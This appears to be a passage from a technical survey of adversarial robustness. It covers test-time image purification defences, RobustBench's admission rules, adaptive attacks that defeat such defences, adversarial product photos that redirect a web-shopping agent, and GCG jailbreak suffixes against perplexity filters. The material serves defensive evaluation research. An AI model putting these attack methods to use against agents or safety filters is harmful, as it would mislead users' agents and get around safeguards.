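The anti-adversary defence changes each image to make the network more confident in its original prediction. Apart from rare numerical errors, the prediction stays the same, so the defence can't correct a mistake. It does flatten the loss, which makes attacks that rely on gradients or confidence scores less effective. But it failed against RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label. When Croce and colleagues ran RayS with 10,000 queries per image, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

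The original attack on the purifier by Yoon and colleagues used BPDA, although the purifier consists of forward passes through which ordinary software can compute exact gradients. Ten attack steps with exact gradients, averaged over 200 random draws per step, lowered accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7%. Against Hedge Defense, Croce and colleagues combined BPDA with four draws per gradient. They prepared the attack on a version of the defence shortened from 20 steps to 5, then tested the images on the full version.

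### Counterattacks for CLIP

Since 2025, researchers have proposed similar defences for CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space and labels an image with the nearest description. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), which names Hedge Defense as the closest earlier method, uses PGD to move the received image as far as possible from its original position in that space. This is meant to move the image out of the region an attacker pushed it into.

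In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) object that moving away from the starting point need not lead towards the right answer. At 4/255, they measured an average accuracy over six datasets of 16.46% when the attack targeted undefended CLIP, and 1.28% when it took the counterattack into account.

Their own defence, ATAC, estimates a correction from flipped and rotated copies of the image, without an optimisation loop. It scored 76.67% in the first test and 7.21% when the attack included the defence. ATAC's higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones, 80.94% against 60.20% over 13 datasets, had been a warning sign. As with label leaking in adversarial training, the attack reveals the correct label, here through the direction in which it pushes the image. ATAC's advantage shrank when the attack stopped at the first wrong answer.

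Adapting CLIP itself takes much longer. In Su and Balogh's tests, R-TPT, which tunes the text prompts for each image, took 916 seconds to classify 1,000 images, compared with 21 seconds for the counterattack and under 4 for CLIP alone.

*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) tested the counterattack with 100 steps of PGD and also found it highly vulnerable. Yet in the same month, June 2026, *Beyond False Stability* (2026) tested defences for CLIP only with adversarial images made against the undefended model. It calls this the standard white-box setting, although the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

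### The missing second-order term

Even an attack that includes the optimisation loop can go wrong in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose a purifier improves an image $z$ by gradient descent on some objective $G$, with step size $\eta$:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\nabla G(z_t).$$

The attacker needs to know how a change in $z_t$ affects $z_{t+1}$. Differentiating the step gives

$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial z_t} = I - \eta\,\nabla^2 G(z_t).$$

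The second derivatives in $\nabla^2 G$ describe how the purifier's correction changes with the image. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, warn that attacks often lose this term because the software treats the inner gradient $\nabla G$ as a constant. Only the identity $I$ then remains, so with plain gradient descent the attack becomes BPDA with the identity, even if the tester believes it uses exact gradients.

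For example, suppose each purification step halves any change in one direction and leaves changes in another direction untouched. After five steps, only 1/32 of a change in the first direction remains. If the classifier is twice as sensitive to the first direction, an attack without the second-order term will favour that direction, even though an equal change in the second has 16 times the effect.

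As with guided purifiers, the software leaves out these second derivatives unless the tester asks for them. Averaging over random draws with EOT doesn't restore them, because they are missing from every gradient in the average.

Wesego and Rooshenas use CLIPure, a 2025 defence that optimises an image's position in CLIP's shared space, to illustrate the problem. The reported accuracies of its two versions under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 were 91.1% and 88.0%. Restoring the missing term reduced both to 0.0%. Before this correction, *MANI-Pure* (2025), a paper proposing another purifier, had listed CLIPure at 83% or more in every column of its comparison.

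An attack can break a defence even if it uses an incomplete gradient. The gradient in the successful attack on closed-loop control left out how the offsets depend on the image. But if such an attack fails, the defence may still be weak.

*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) describes a purifier that searches near the received image for a version that a score model can reconstruct well from noisy copies. With fixed random numbers, it kept 69.08% accuracy at 8/255 against an attacker who knew the purifier and its random seeds. This result is uncertain because the attack used the identity in place of the purifier's gradient. Extending the attack from 20 steps to 200 lowered accuracy only slightly, to 67.9% on a sample of 1,000 images, but extra steps don't make up for the missing gradient.

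### TARO: two noise levels at once

TARO, the defence that Wesego and Rooshenas propose in the same paper, also optimises the input, guided by a diffusion model. Earlier defences of this kind include ScoreOpt, from *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (2023), and the method in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023). The second method first makes the image more probable according to the diffusion model, then classifies it with the same model. Chen and colleagues reported 75.67% robust accuracy for it.

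According to Wesego and Rooshenas, such methods typically use one noise level per update, so they face the same trade-off as DiffPure in choosing it. The basic version of TARO uses two levels:

1. Make one copy of the current image with a little noise and another with more.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean picture from each. Call the estimates $u_f$ (fine) and $u_c$ (coarse).
3. Form the target $u_c + \gamma(u_f - u_c)$.
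4. Move the current image a small step towards the target, and repeat.

The main tests on CIFAR-10 used 20 repetitions and $\gamma = 1.4$. With this $\gamma$, if the coarse estimate of a pixel value is 100 and the fine estimate is 110, the target is 114, which is beyond the fine estimate and so exaggerates the detail that the coarse one lost.

A second version adds a network from AAOpt, an earlier defence by the same researchers. The network is trained on adversarial perturbations and checks whether the difference between the received and corrected images looks like one. The table compares two tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both with EOT.

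| Defence | No attack | PGD, approximate gradient | AutoAttack, full optimisation path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreOpt | 91.21% | 64.96% | 74.22% |
| AAOpt | 91.53% | 85.12% | 85.54% |
| TARO | 93.41% | 88.27% | 71.09% |
| TARO with the perturbation network | 92.61% | 86.91% | 87.50% |

Basic TARO scored 88.27% against an attack that used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the optimisation, almost 15 points above the best model on RobustBench. When the attack followed the full path, accuracy was 17 points lower, below the RobustBench record. The version with the perturbation network stayed at 87.50%, but it had to be trained on examples of attacks. The full-path test covered only 128 images, so its margin of error is about 6 to 8 points.

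Stronger attacks may well lower these figures. ScoreOpt did 9 points better against the full-path attack than against the approximate one, although the full-path attack should be stronger. Lee and Kim had already found AutoAttack weaker than PGD with EOT against diffusion purification, but Wesego and Rooshenas report no PGD test along the full path.

Basic TARO also did worse under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, where it scored 69.21%, than under the per-pixel budget of 8/255. DiffPure shows the usual order in the same tables, with 82.11% under the $\ell_2$ budget and 51.25% under the per-pixel budget. An $\ell_2$ change of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each value by only about 2.3 brightness steps, and the per-pixel budget allows 8. Many of the successful $\ell_2$ attacks would therefore probably fit, or nearly fit, within 8/255, and the per-pixel attack seems to have missed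 them. Wesego and Rooshenas instead suggest that TARO has more trouble correcting smoother, more widely distributed changes, but an attacker with the per-pixel budget can make smooth changes too.

Removing a step in the purifier that blocks gradients also changed accuracy little, and TARO with the perturbation network kept 90.1% accuracy under the low-frequency attack from the previous section, in trials of 64 images. Comparing TARO with the static model can't show whether this robustness is real, because the classifier alone has 0.0% robust accuracy. All of TARO's measured robustness comes from the purifier, so the result depends on how well the attack gets through it.

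The main PGD tests also averaged 20 purified copies for each prediction. Five optimisation steps on 128 pictures took 1.38 seconds on an A100 GPU. If the time grows in proportion to the number of steps and copies, 20 steps with 20 copies would take about 110 seconds for the same 128 pictures, or almost a second per picture. As of December 2026, no other research group appears to have published a test of TARO.

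## RobustBench: why single-pass deterministic models are ranked separately

No single attack worked against all the defences that optimise at prediction time, so a fair ranking of them would need a new test for each. RobustBench avoids this problem by restricting which models can enter. Croce and colleagues set it up because researchers often could not tell which defences worked, despite having written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples.

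An earlier project, RobustML, collected defenders' claims and relied on other researchers to test them, but too few did. The maintainers of RobustBench instead test entries themselves, using AutoAttack. Entrants must publish a paper on their method and normally hand over the trained network. Anyone may submit results from a stronger attack. On the RobustBench website, the maintainers argue that they can mostly estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks, but only if they limit the kinds of model they accept.

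### Three admission rules

A model must have gradients that are generally non-zero, a fully deterministic forward pass, and no optimisation loop in that pass. These requirements are meant to exclude defences that make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust.

The gradient rule excludes models that round their inputs, such as those with thermometer encoding. Attacks that need no gradients still work on such models, but Croce and colleagues consider these attacks weaker. BPDA also works, but it is hard to standardise because the tester has to choose a suitable stand-in for each defence. Croce and colleagues also knew of no defence that had achieved competitive robustness through zero gradients alone.

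The determinism rule excludes random transformations, diffusion purification and randomised smoothing. When a model's predictions vary from run to run, robust accuracy needs a different definition. Randomness also makes gradients noisy, which weakens standard attacks, and averaging gradients over many random draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT) doesn't always fix this. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness and that some robustness certificates depend on it.

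The ban on optimisation loops excludes defences such as Hedge Defense and TARO. Computing gradients through a loop is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation, and testers usually have to combine several hand-designed losses for each defence.

Croce and colleagues preferred a reliable ranking to one open to every defence. They acknowledged that their restrictions could bias the leaderboard and promised to lift them if reliable standard tests for the excluded defences became available.

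### The rules in 2026

The project description that Croce and colleagues publish with their software still listed the same three rules in May 2026. They write that defences which break these rules often only hinder gradient attacks, "except those that can present concrete provable guarantees". Despite this exception, randomised smoothing cannot enter because it breaks the determinism rule. A deterministic network with a provable guarantee may enter, and the leaderboard includes one.

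The rules may have stayed the same partly because the project has had little recent activity. The newest CIFAR-10 entries in the description date from 2024. As of August 2025, the project's code had last changed in March, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

The condition for lifting the restrictions does not seem to have been met either. Before diffusion purification could have a standard test, researchers would have to settle their dispute over how to count a successful attack.

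### 90.8% under AutoAttack, 18.2% under an adaptive attack

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a defence that illustrates what the determinism rule guards against:

1. Take a trained classifier and freeze its parameters.
2. Put a small denoising network in front of it. A shortcut connection lets the image pass through almost unchanged.
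3. Train only the denoiser with adversarial training, at a learning rate of about one millionth and for at most one pass through the data. Ordinary adversarial training takes dozens of passes.
4. Make three such models and pick one at random for each prediction.

The denoiser makes gradients almost useless to an attacker. This was surprising, because the denoiser contains no rounding or other step that blocks gradients, and its shortcut connections would normally help gradients flow. Choosing a model at random hinders Square Attack, because the scores the attack compares may come from different models.

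The table shows the accuracy of a small network, ResNet-18, on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255.

| | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
| One classifier with denoiser | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three classifiers | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| Random choice of three, with denoisers | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

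The denoiser stops PGD but not Square Attack, and the random choice does the reverse. Together they stop both attacks, although the defence has almost no real robustness. Because the denoiser barely changes the image, the attack in the last column can leave it out and follow the gradient of the classifier alone.

Boytsov and colleagues estimated that their best ensembles of ordinary classifiers had 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on ImageNet. The best RobustBench models in their comparison had 71.1%, 42.7% and 59.6%. Their samples of 200 to 500 images were too small to establish a record. The BPDA attack reduced the ensembles' accuracy to 5%, 3% and 0%.

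The gap grew when they used classifiers adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255. The random ensemble then scored 90.8% under AutoAttack at 8/255, 17 points above the current RobustBench record. Adversarial examples made on the classifiers without their denoisers reduced accuracy to 18.2%.

AutoAttack has a version for random models, but it contains only gradient attacks, so Boytsov and colleagues had to add Square Attack. The standard version prints a warning when it detects randomness, but they say the warning is easy to miss. A model can also be random by accident if somebody forgets to switch off dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network.

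Randomness alone does not defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also tested an ensemble that chose randomly among three networks with different architectures and no denoisers. Individually, the networks averaged 30% accuracy under PGD. The ensemble had 64% accuracy under ordinary PGD but only 29% under AutoAttack. Their misleading AutoAttack results came from combining randomness with masked gradients.

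The determinism rule reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A single classifier with a denoiser appears to satisfy all three rules. The 2/255 classifier with a denoiser scored 41.0% under AutoAttack but 15.2% on adversarial examples made without the denoiser, so AutoAttack overestimated its robustness by at least 25.8 points. For the random ensemble, the gap was 73 points.

RobustBench's maintainers also flag an entry as potentially unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. For this model, Square Attack lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 41.0%.

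### Thirteen defences and no common attack

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences. Most of the defences' designers had already tried adaptive attacks, but stronger ones substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. The table gives five examples on CIFAR-10, all with a perturbation budget of 8/255 except the first, which had about a third of that.

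| Defence | Problem with the original test | Original accuracy | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of several deliberately diverse networks | Too few attack steps, and too small | 48.4% | 0% |
| Networks that each predict one digit of a code for the class | Numerical errors spoiled the gradients | 57% | Under 5% |
| Random mixing of the input with other images | Averaged finished attacks instead of gradients | About 57% | 43.9% |
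| A classifier with adversarially trained detectors | The attack also tried to fool detectors that did not matter | 30% | 11% |
| Activation function that keeps only the largest values | Gradients held only for extremely small changes | 50.0% | 0.16% |

Tramèr and colleagues needed only known techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on every defence. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. The ensemble of Boytsov and colleagues, for example, stops AutoAttack without being robust. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the thirteen defences, and it only partly succeeded on two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

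RobustBench claims only that AutoAttack is accurate for most models that meet its rules. The last defence in the table is an exception. RobustBench accepted a network of this type, but AutoAttack overestimated its robustness. Tramèr and colleagues reduced a similar network's accuracy to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step of their attack.

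Their claim about automation is now less certain. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for various defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples. In the first version, the best agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations. In the later conference version, a group of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of simplified ones written for teaching.

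Newer models would probably do better. An agent that designs a separate attack for each defence could in principle become the standard test that random and optimising defences lack. It would have to be far more reliable than these agents. Otherwise, a defence might score well only because the agent failed to break it.

### Reasons for isolating a single pass

One of the main reasons Croce and colleagues give for ranking deterministic models separately is that robust accuracy has a clear meaning for them. With a randomised model, even clean accuracy can be uncertain. One randomised defence that Tramèr and colleagues tested misclassified unaltered images on 5–10% of runs, so an attacker could resubmit an ordinary image until it was misclassified.

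A single test can also serve every entry. *AutoAdvExBench* offers some support for this. Carlini and colleagues included only one or a few versions of adversarial training because the dozens of variants differ in training details that don't matter to an attacker. An attack that works on one probably works on the others.

A third reason is that ranking these models separately makes it easier to tell what caused an improvement. If a system consists of only one network, an improvement must come from its training, data or architecture. Croce and colleagues want to identify the best ideas for training robust models, though they don't give easier attribution as a reason for the rules.

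When a defence combines several steps, it is easy to credit the wrong one for its robustness. ME-Net, another of the thirteen defences, drops random pixels and rebuilds the image before classification. Tramèr and colleagues reduced one version to 15% accuracy, then attacked its classifier without the preprocessing and could not get accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining robustness therefore seems to have come from training on rebuilt images rather than from rebuilding them at prediction time.

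Another possible reason is to compare models that use similar compute per prediction, but this is also an inference, and the rules only partly achieve it. They exclude optimisation loops, which made some defences hundreds of times slower, but they don't limit the size of the network. *Better Diffusion Models* has one entry with 70.69% robust accuracy and another, from a much smaller network, with 67.31%. Comparing entries at similar compute therefore means choosing ones with the same architecture.

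The final reason is that others can reuse the trained networks. Croce and colleagues publish many of them, and each can be loaded with two lines of code. They note that researchers have already used these networks to test new attacks and defences that act at prediction time. Sharing them this way saves a lot of work. *AutoAdvExBench* started with 211 papers with published code, but its researchers could get the defences from only 46 to run, despite spending hours on the others.

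A separate score for a network gives the builder of a pipeline a baseline, as the static models did in the re-test of nine optimising defences. The claim that testing a network alone makes it a better component for a pipeline is an inference.

### Ensembles that meet the rules

Because the rules don't limit the number of networks in a forward pass, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes several ensembles that always combine the same networks in the same way.

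| Entry | Components | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, for comparison | One network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MixedNUTS | Two networks | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Adaptive Smoothing | Two networks and a third that mixes their outputs | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| *Adversarial Robustness: From Self-Supervised Pre-Training to Fine-Tuning* | Three copies of one architecture | 86.04% | 51.56% |

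MixedNUTS and Adaptive Smoothing make about a quarter fewer errors on unaltered images than the record holder, but their robust accuracy is 4 to 6 points lower. Their scores also can't be attributed to a single network.

A forward pass may contain a repeated calculation, as long as it isn't an optimisation. For example, Croce and colleagues list the larger version of SODEF, which uses a solver for differential equations.

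The rules therefore separate models by how easily a standard attack can test them. This often, but not always, matches whether a defence uses a single model and a single phase.

### Objections to the restriction

The most direct objection to the rules is that they may bias the ranking, as Croce and colleagues acknowledge. In 2021, they observed that the best entries were all variants of PGD adversarial training. This could partly reflect the rules, since we can't tell from the leaderboard whether an excluded approach works better.

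The results so far suggest that the bias is small for defences without a robustness proof. Random transformations, purification and optimisation loops mostly lost their apparent advantage once attackers adapted to them, though TARO may be an exception. The effect of excluding randomised smoothing is harder to assess, because its certified accuracy cannot be compared directly with the leaderboard's figures.

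The rules might also discourage researchers from working on useful designs that can't enter. There is little sign of this in purification, where new defences have continued to appear in 2025 and 2026.

A more visible problem is that researchers use AutoAttack on defences for which RobustBench does not consider it reliable. Boytsov and colleagues did so without realising that it could fail on random models. CLIPure's misleading AutoAttack scores are another example. The admission rules protect the leaderboard from such errors but do not affect what researchers report elsewhere.

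Another objection is that deployed systems are usually pipelines, so a score for one network does not show how the whole system will behave. A service may compress an image, check it and combine several predictions. For instance, the realistic compressor that Räber and colleagues tested made leading RobustBench models less robust.

Croce and colleagues also warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment, because real attackers may not keep to small pixel changes. Ordinary conditions such as fog can also cause errors. In their demonstration on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, a network with ordinary training had 74.4% accuracy, while three robust networks had between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for robust networks, since adversarial training helps on average across the 15 or so kinds of image damage in the same collection.

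## A web-shopping agent: the same input defences against two attackers

A ranking of single networks leaves out pipelines such as a shopping agent, which receives a picture of a web page, chooses a product and clicks on it. Sellers supply many of the photos on the page, and some may want to influence the choice. A developer who builds the agent on somebody else's vision-language model (which takes images and text and answers in text) can defend it without retraining by filtering the page image before the model receives it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* compares several such filters on the same agent, against an attacker who doesn't know about the filter and one who optimises the attack through it.

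### Five products and one altered photo

The agent in the main tests uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. Each page measures 960 by 540 pixels and shows five product cards and a search box containing a product's name. Each card has a photo of 176 by 176 pixels above a number, a price and a rating. The agent has to give the number of the card that shows the named product, and it does so on 93% of pages when there is no filter or attack. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) earlier attacked agents in a similar five-product shop.

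The attacker alters the photo on one of the four wrong cards and tries to make the agent choose that card. The budget for altering the photo is 64/255, eight times the usual one. People can see changes this large, but two annotators sorted 200 altered photos into product classes at least as accurately as 100 unaltered ones. The correct choice on each page therefore stays clear.

The grey-box attacker has the agent's model but doesn't know about the filter. This attacker uses eight kinds of altered photo. Five have smooth changes spread over large areas. The other three are built to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, because a shop may process a photo before displaying it. Without a filter, at least one of the eight succeeded on 43 of 60 pages.

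For each filter and page, the researchers count only the most damaging of the eight photos. This makes their grey-box attacker somewhat stronger than a real seller, who would have to pick one photo without seeing how the filter handles it.

The adaptive attacker knows both the filter and the exact page. It starts from a grey-box photo and takes 60 PGD steps through the filter, averaging over two random draws per step if the filter is random. It uses BPDA for JPEG and exact, checkpointed gradients for diffusion purifiers.

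### Robustness at equal clean cost

A filter that destroys most of the picture can stop an attack but also make the agent useless. The researchers therefore compare filters by how many percentage points of accuracy the agent loses on unaltered pages.

Their main purifier, DC-4, is a fast version of an existing method called Divide-and-Conquer, with four denoising steps instead of 200. On a scale where 1 is the diffusion model's maximum noise level, it adds noise up to 0.4 in the 15% of the page to which the model responds most strongly and up to 0.2 elsewhere. For each low-compute filter, the researchers chose the setting that reduced performance on clean pages the most without exceeding DC-4's reduction of 3.0 points. For JPEG, that was quality 60.

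The table gives accuracy under both attacks at 64/255, with 95% intervals in brackets. The clean costs come from 200 other pages.

| Filter | Clean cost, points | Attacked pages | Grey-box attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 60 | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 8.3% (1.7–16.7) |
| Random noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 3.4 | 60 | 39.6% (28.3–51.3) | 12.1% (5.0–20.0) |
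| Diffusion, level 0.2 everywhere | 4.0 | 60 | 85.0% (75.0–93.3) | 50.8% (38.3–63.3) |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 60 | 87.5% (79.2–94.2) | 57.5% (45.0–70.0) |
| Stronger version of DC-4, with level 0.3 outside the mask | 5.3 | 60 | 89.2% (81.7–95.8) | 80.8% (70.8–90.0) |
| SSNI, which estimates the level from the input | 2.5 | 20 | 45.0% (25.0–65.0) | 30.0% (10.0–50.0) |
| DiffCAP, which stops adding noise by a rule | 1.0 | 20 | 25.0% (10.0–45.0) | 10.0% (0.0–25.0) |

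Against the grey-box attacker, DC-4 is 47.5 points ahead of JPEG. The two are only roughly matched on the points they lose on clean pages, since the interval for DC-4's loss runs from −0.3 to 6.5 points, but a different match would not close the gap. The best low-compute setting, JPEG at quality 10, kept 68.3% and lost 7.5 points on clean pages. On 273 further pages, DC-4 kept 83.2% and the best of the matched low-compute filters kept 44.0%. On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 78.3% and 28.3% against the three photos built to survive processing.

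However, the grey-box test is harder for JPEG than for DC-4. The attacker didn't know which filter was in use, but had prepared those three photos for compression at qualities from 60 to 95, a range that includes the JPEG filter's setting. The attacker had not prepared any photos for a diffusion model.

Processing by the shop can also weaken the attack before the agent sees the page. When the researchers halved the size of the three hardened photos, compressed them at quality 75 and enlarged them again, DC-4 kept 90.8% and the matched low-compute filters up to 68.3%. The same processing cut the smooth changes' success to 2 of 60 pages.

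### How far the adaptive figures could still fall

The adaptive figures are upper bounds, because a better attack might succeed on more pages. This leaves much more doubt about DC-4, which could in principle lose all of its 57.5 points, than about JPEG, which has only 8.3 left to lose. Like DiffPure, DC-4 is also harder to attack than a fixed filter.

In the first of two checks on the attack, the researchers extended it from 60 to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a restart. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.0% for diffusion at a fixed level of 0.2, so 60 steps had not been enough there. For DC-4, it fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%. But DC-4's accuracy in the main test was just 57.5%, so the check seems to have extended a much less successful attack. It gives little idea of how much more steps would strengthen the attack used in the main test.

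The second check varied the budget on ten pages, because accuracy that doesn't fall as the budget grows is a symptom of masked gradients. DC-4 kept 70% at 8/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. The small rise could easily be chance, and the later fall is reassuring. But 70% at 8/255 is well below the 97.5% in the first check, where the budget was eight times as large. If the two sets of pages and attacks are comparable, the attack did worse with a larger budget, and some masking remains.

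Using more noise outside the mask raised DC-4's accuracy under the adaptive attack from 57.5% to 80.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy by a further 2.3 points. More noise may remove more of the attacker's change, but it also makes the gradients noisier, and this test can't separate the two effects.

### A page is not a large CIFAR-10 picture

The diffusion model in these purifiers works on 256-by-256-pixel images, and the original Divide-and-Conquer method shrinks every input to that size. This does little harm to a photo of a single large object, but it leaves each product photo on a shop page about 47 pixels wide and 83 high.

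The loss is even larger for small text. On 250 questions from TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, the purifier lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 points (29.5–42.0) with resizing. When it instead cleaned overlapping tiles at full resolution, accuracy fell by 4.0 points (0.5–7.6). On shop pages, the drop was 16.5 points with resizing and 3.0 with tiling.

Part of the difference on text comes from how the random draws are combined. The 4.0-point loss is for a vote over 20 draws. If the agent's score is the average accuracy of single draws, the same tiled purifier lowers clean accuracy by 10.8 points. Different draws blur different letters, so a vote can correct some of the resulting mistakes. A random purifier's clean accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the draws were combined.

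Voting also takes time. One draw took 1.41 seconds on a TextVQA photo, so 20 draws in sequence would take about 28 seconds. On shop pages, the researchers averaged the model's scores over four draws of 1.05 seconds each. The original 200-step procedure took 45.57 seconds per draw, with about the same accuracy and robustness. Seip and Hein had dismissed diffusion purification as too slow for interactive agents, but that objection is much weaker with four steps instead of 200.

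A page also differs from an ordinary test photo in that only a small part of it affects the agent's answer. Blanking the photo of the named product cut the undefended agent's accuracy to 21%, about the same as guessing, while blanking another product's photo left it at 93.5%. On TextVQA, changes of up to 8/255 confined to the letters succeeded on 64% of 50 photos, while changes to an equal area without text succeeded on 5% of 21. The attack on the letters had more steps and a restart, but even with equal effort it succeeded on half of the photos.

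Cleaning only the product photos saves almost no accuracy compared with cleaning the whole page. Cleaning everything except the photos lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, so the purifier does its damage in the photos, which are also where the attacker acts.

### Estimating where and how strongly to clean

Several recent purifiers are designed to limit this damage by estimating from the input where the attack is or how strong it is. On shop pages, neither kind of estimate increased robustness against the grey-box attacker for the same loss of performance on clean pages.

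DC-4 uses its mask to estimate the place. Without the mask, its accuracy was 84.2% instead of 87.5%, a difference of 3.3 points (interval −1.7 to 9.2). On the 273 further pages, the difference was 1.6 points (−0.7 to 4.0). Extending the mask's higher noise level to the whole page lowered clean accuracy by another 8.5 points and did not make the agent more robust.

SSNI estimates a noise level for each page. It kept 56.7% accuracy on the 60 attacked pages, while a fixed level of 0.175, with the same clean accuracy, kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimates averaged 0.048 on these pages and worked better than a fixed level of 0.048, which kept only 33.3%. But its estimates for the altered photo were too low, only about 1% higher than for the clean page, because its estimator barely distinguishes a smooth change from ordinary picture content.

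### Other tests of filters on visual agents

Three other studies from 2026 tested JPEG compression of agents' input images as a defence, with very different results. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender.

| Study | Budget | JPEG quality | No filter | With JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seip and Hein, on Qwen3-VL | 8/255 | 75 | 93.3% | 21.6% |
| *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* | 8/255 | 50 | 82% | 72% |
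| *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents* | 16/255 | 75 | 91.9% | 75.2% |

In Seip and Hein's five-product shop, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate to 21.6%, hardly more than the 20% expected without an attack. When they included compression in the attack's optimisation, the rate rose again to 53.3%. On three other models, the same method gave rates between 32.4% and 45.1%, so JPEG still helped, but much less than the first test suggested.

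In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) tried to make an agent buy the more expensive of two products when the user had asked for the cheaper one. Blurring reduced the attack's success rate to 68%, and an image encoder with adversarial training reduced it to 58%. Checking the choice against the user's constraint before buying reduced it to 12%, though clean accuracy fell from 96% to 88%. This check works for prices, which software can read and compare, but not for choices that depend on the photos themselves.

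*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why attack success rates should be reported with clean accuracy. Random noise of up to 16/255 halved the attack's success rate to 45.7%, but the agent then completed only 58.5% of the tasks it had completed without the noise. In a shopping test, giving the items on the page random labels reduced the attack's success rate to 11.7%, but clean accuracy fell to 15.9%, so the attack failed largely because the agent could no longer do its tasks.

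Accuracy can depend more on the attack than on the filter. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tests Seip and Hein's JPEG and blur settings on its own web pages. With these settings, accuracy was at least 95.0% against the original attack at 8/255, but at most 31.7% against the 64/255 photos built to survive processing.

### When a seller knows the model but not the filter

A seller can download an open model and use it to prepare an adversarial photo without time pressure. The agent that later visits the shop may run a modified version of the model, but the photo often still works. Photos that Seip and Hein prepared on Qwen3-VL worked almost as well on two fine-tuned versions, while on a third the success rate fell from 94.4% to 57.8%.

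Commercial models are harder to attack. In the same study, photos prepared on three open models at once had almost no effect on Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano. Qian and Kang achieved success rates of 35% to 41% on the older GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with only two products per page and an attacker who knew the page layout.

The developer runs the filter, and a seller who uploads a photo never sees its output. A seller could therefore realistically know the model but not the filter, at least while the developer keeps the filter private and few sellers have a reason to investigate it.

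This position is fragile because a seller can prepare for several likely filters at once. On TextVQA, with perturbations of up to 8/255, JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9% accuracy against attacks prepared for qualities down to 60. Adding an attack prepared for qualities down to 10 lowered accuracy to 57.1%, even though that attacker still didn't know which quality the defender used. A seller who can run the finished agent as a customer could also try several photos and keep the one the agent picks most often.

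The adaptive attacker in these tests, however, knows more than most sellers would. Even a seller who knows which filter the agent uses won't know which products will appear alongside the altered photo, or in what order. A photo that has to work on many different pages is harder to make, so the seller would probably succeed less often than the adaptive attacker, who optimises for a single page.

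## Language-model services: input filters, training and staged checks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce a harmful answer it would normally refuse to give. It counts as an evasion attack because it changes only the input, but the attacker has no reason to keep the change small. Defenders can again act on the input, in training or in the prediction procedure. They can also check the output, which is more useful here than with an image classifier because the model writes its answer piece by piece and the service can stop it partway through.

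### Filtering and rewording the prompt

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) adapted several defences from image classification to chatbots and tested them against GCG, an attack by Zou and colleagues. GCG adds a string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to a harmful request, using gradients and random search to find a string that makes the model comply.

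These strings usually look like gibberish, so Jain and colleagues tried a filter that measures perplexity, or how improbable a language model finds a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The filter rejects prompts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, but a long ordinary request can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Forty tokens with a probability of 1/20 followed by ten with a probability of 1/100,000 have a combined perplexity of only about 110. Another version of the filter therefore checks ten tokens at a time, and would measure a perplexity of 100,000 for the last ten.

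Both versions caught nearly every string from the standard attack, but they also rejected 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions on average. Against an attacker who knew about the filter, the whole-prompt version failed almost completely, while the ten-token version still caught at least about two-thirds of the strings.

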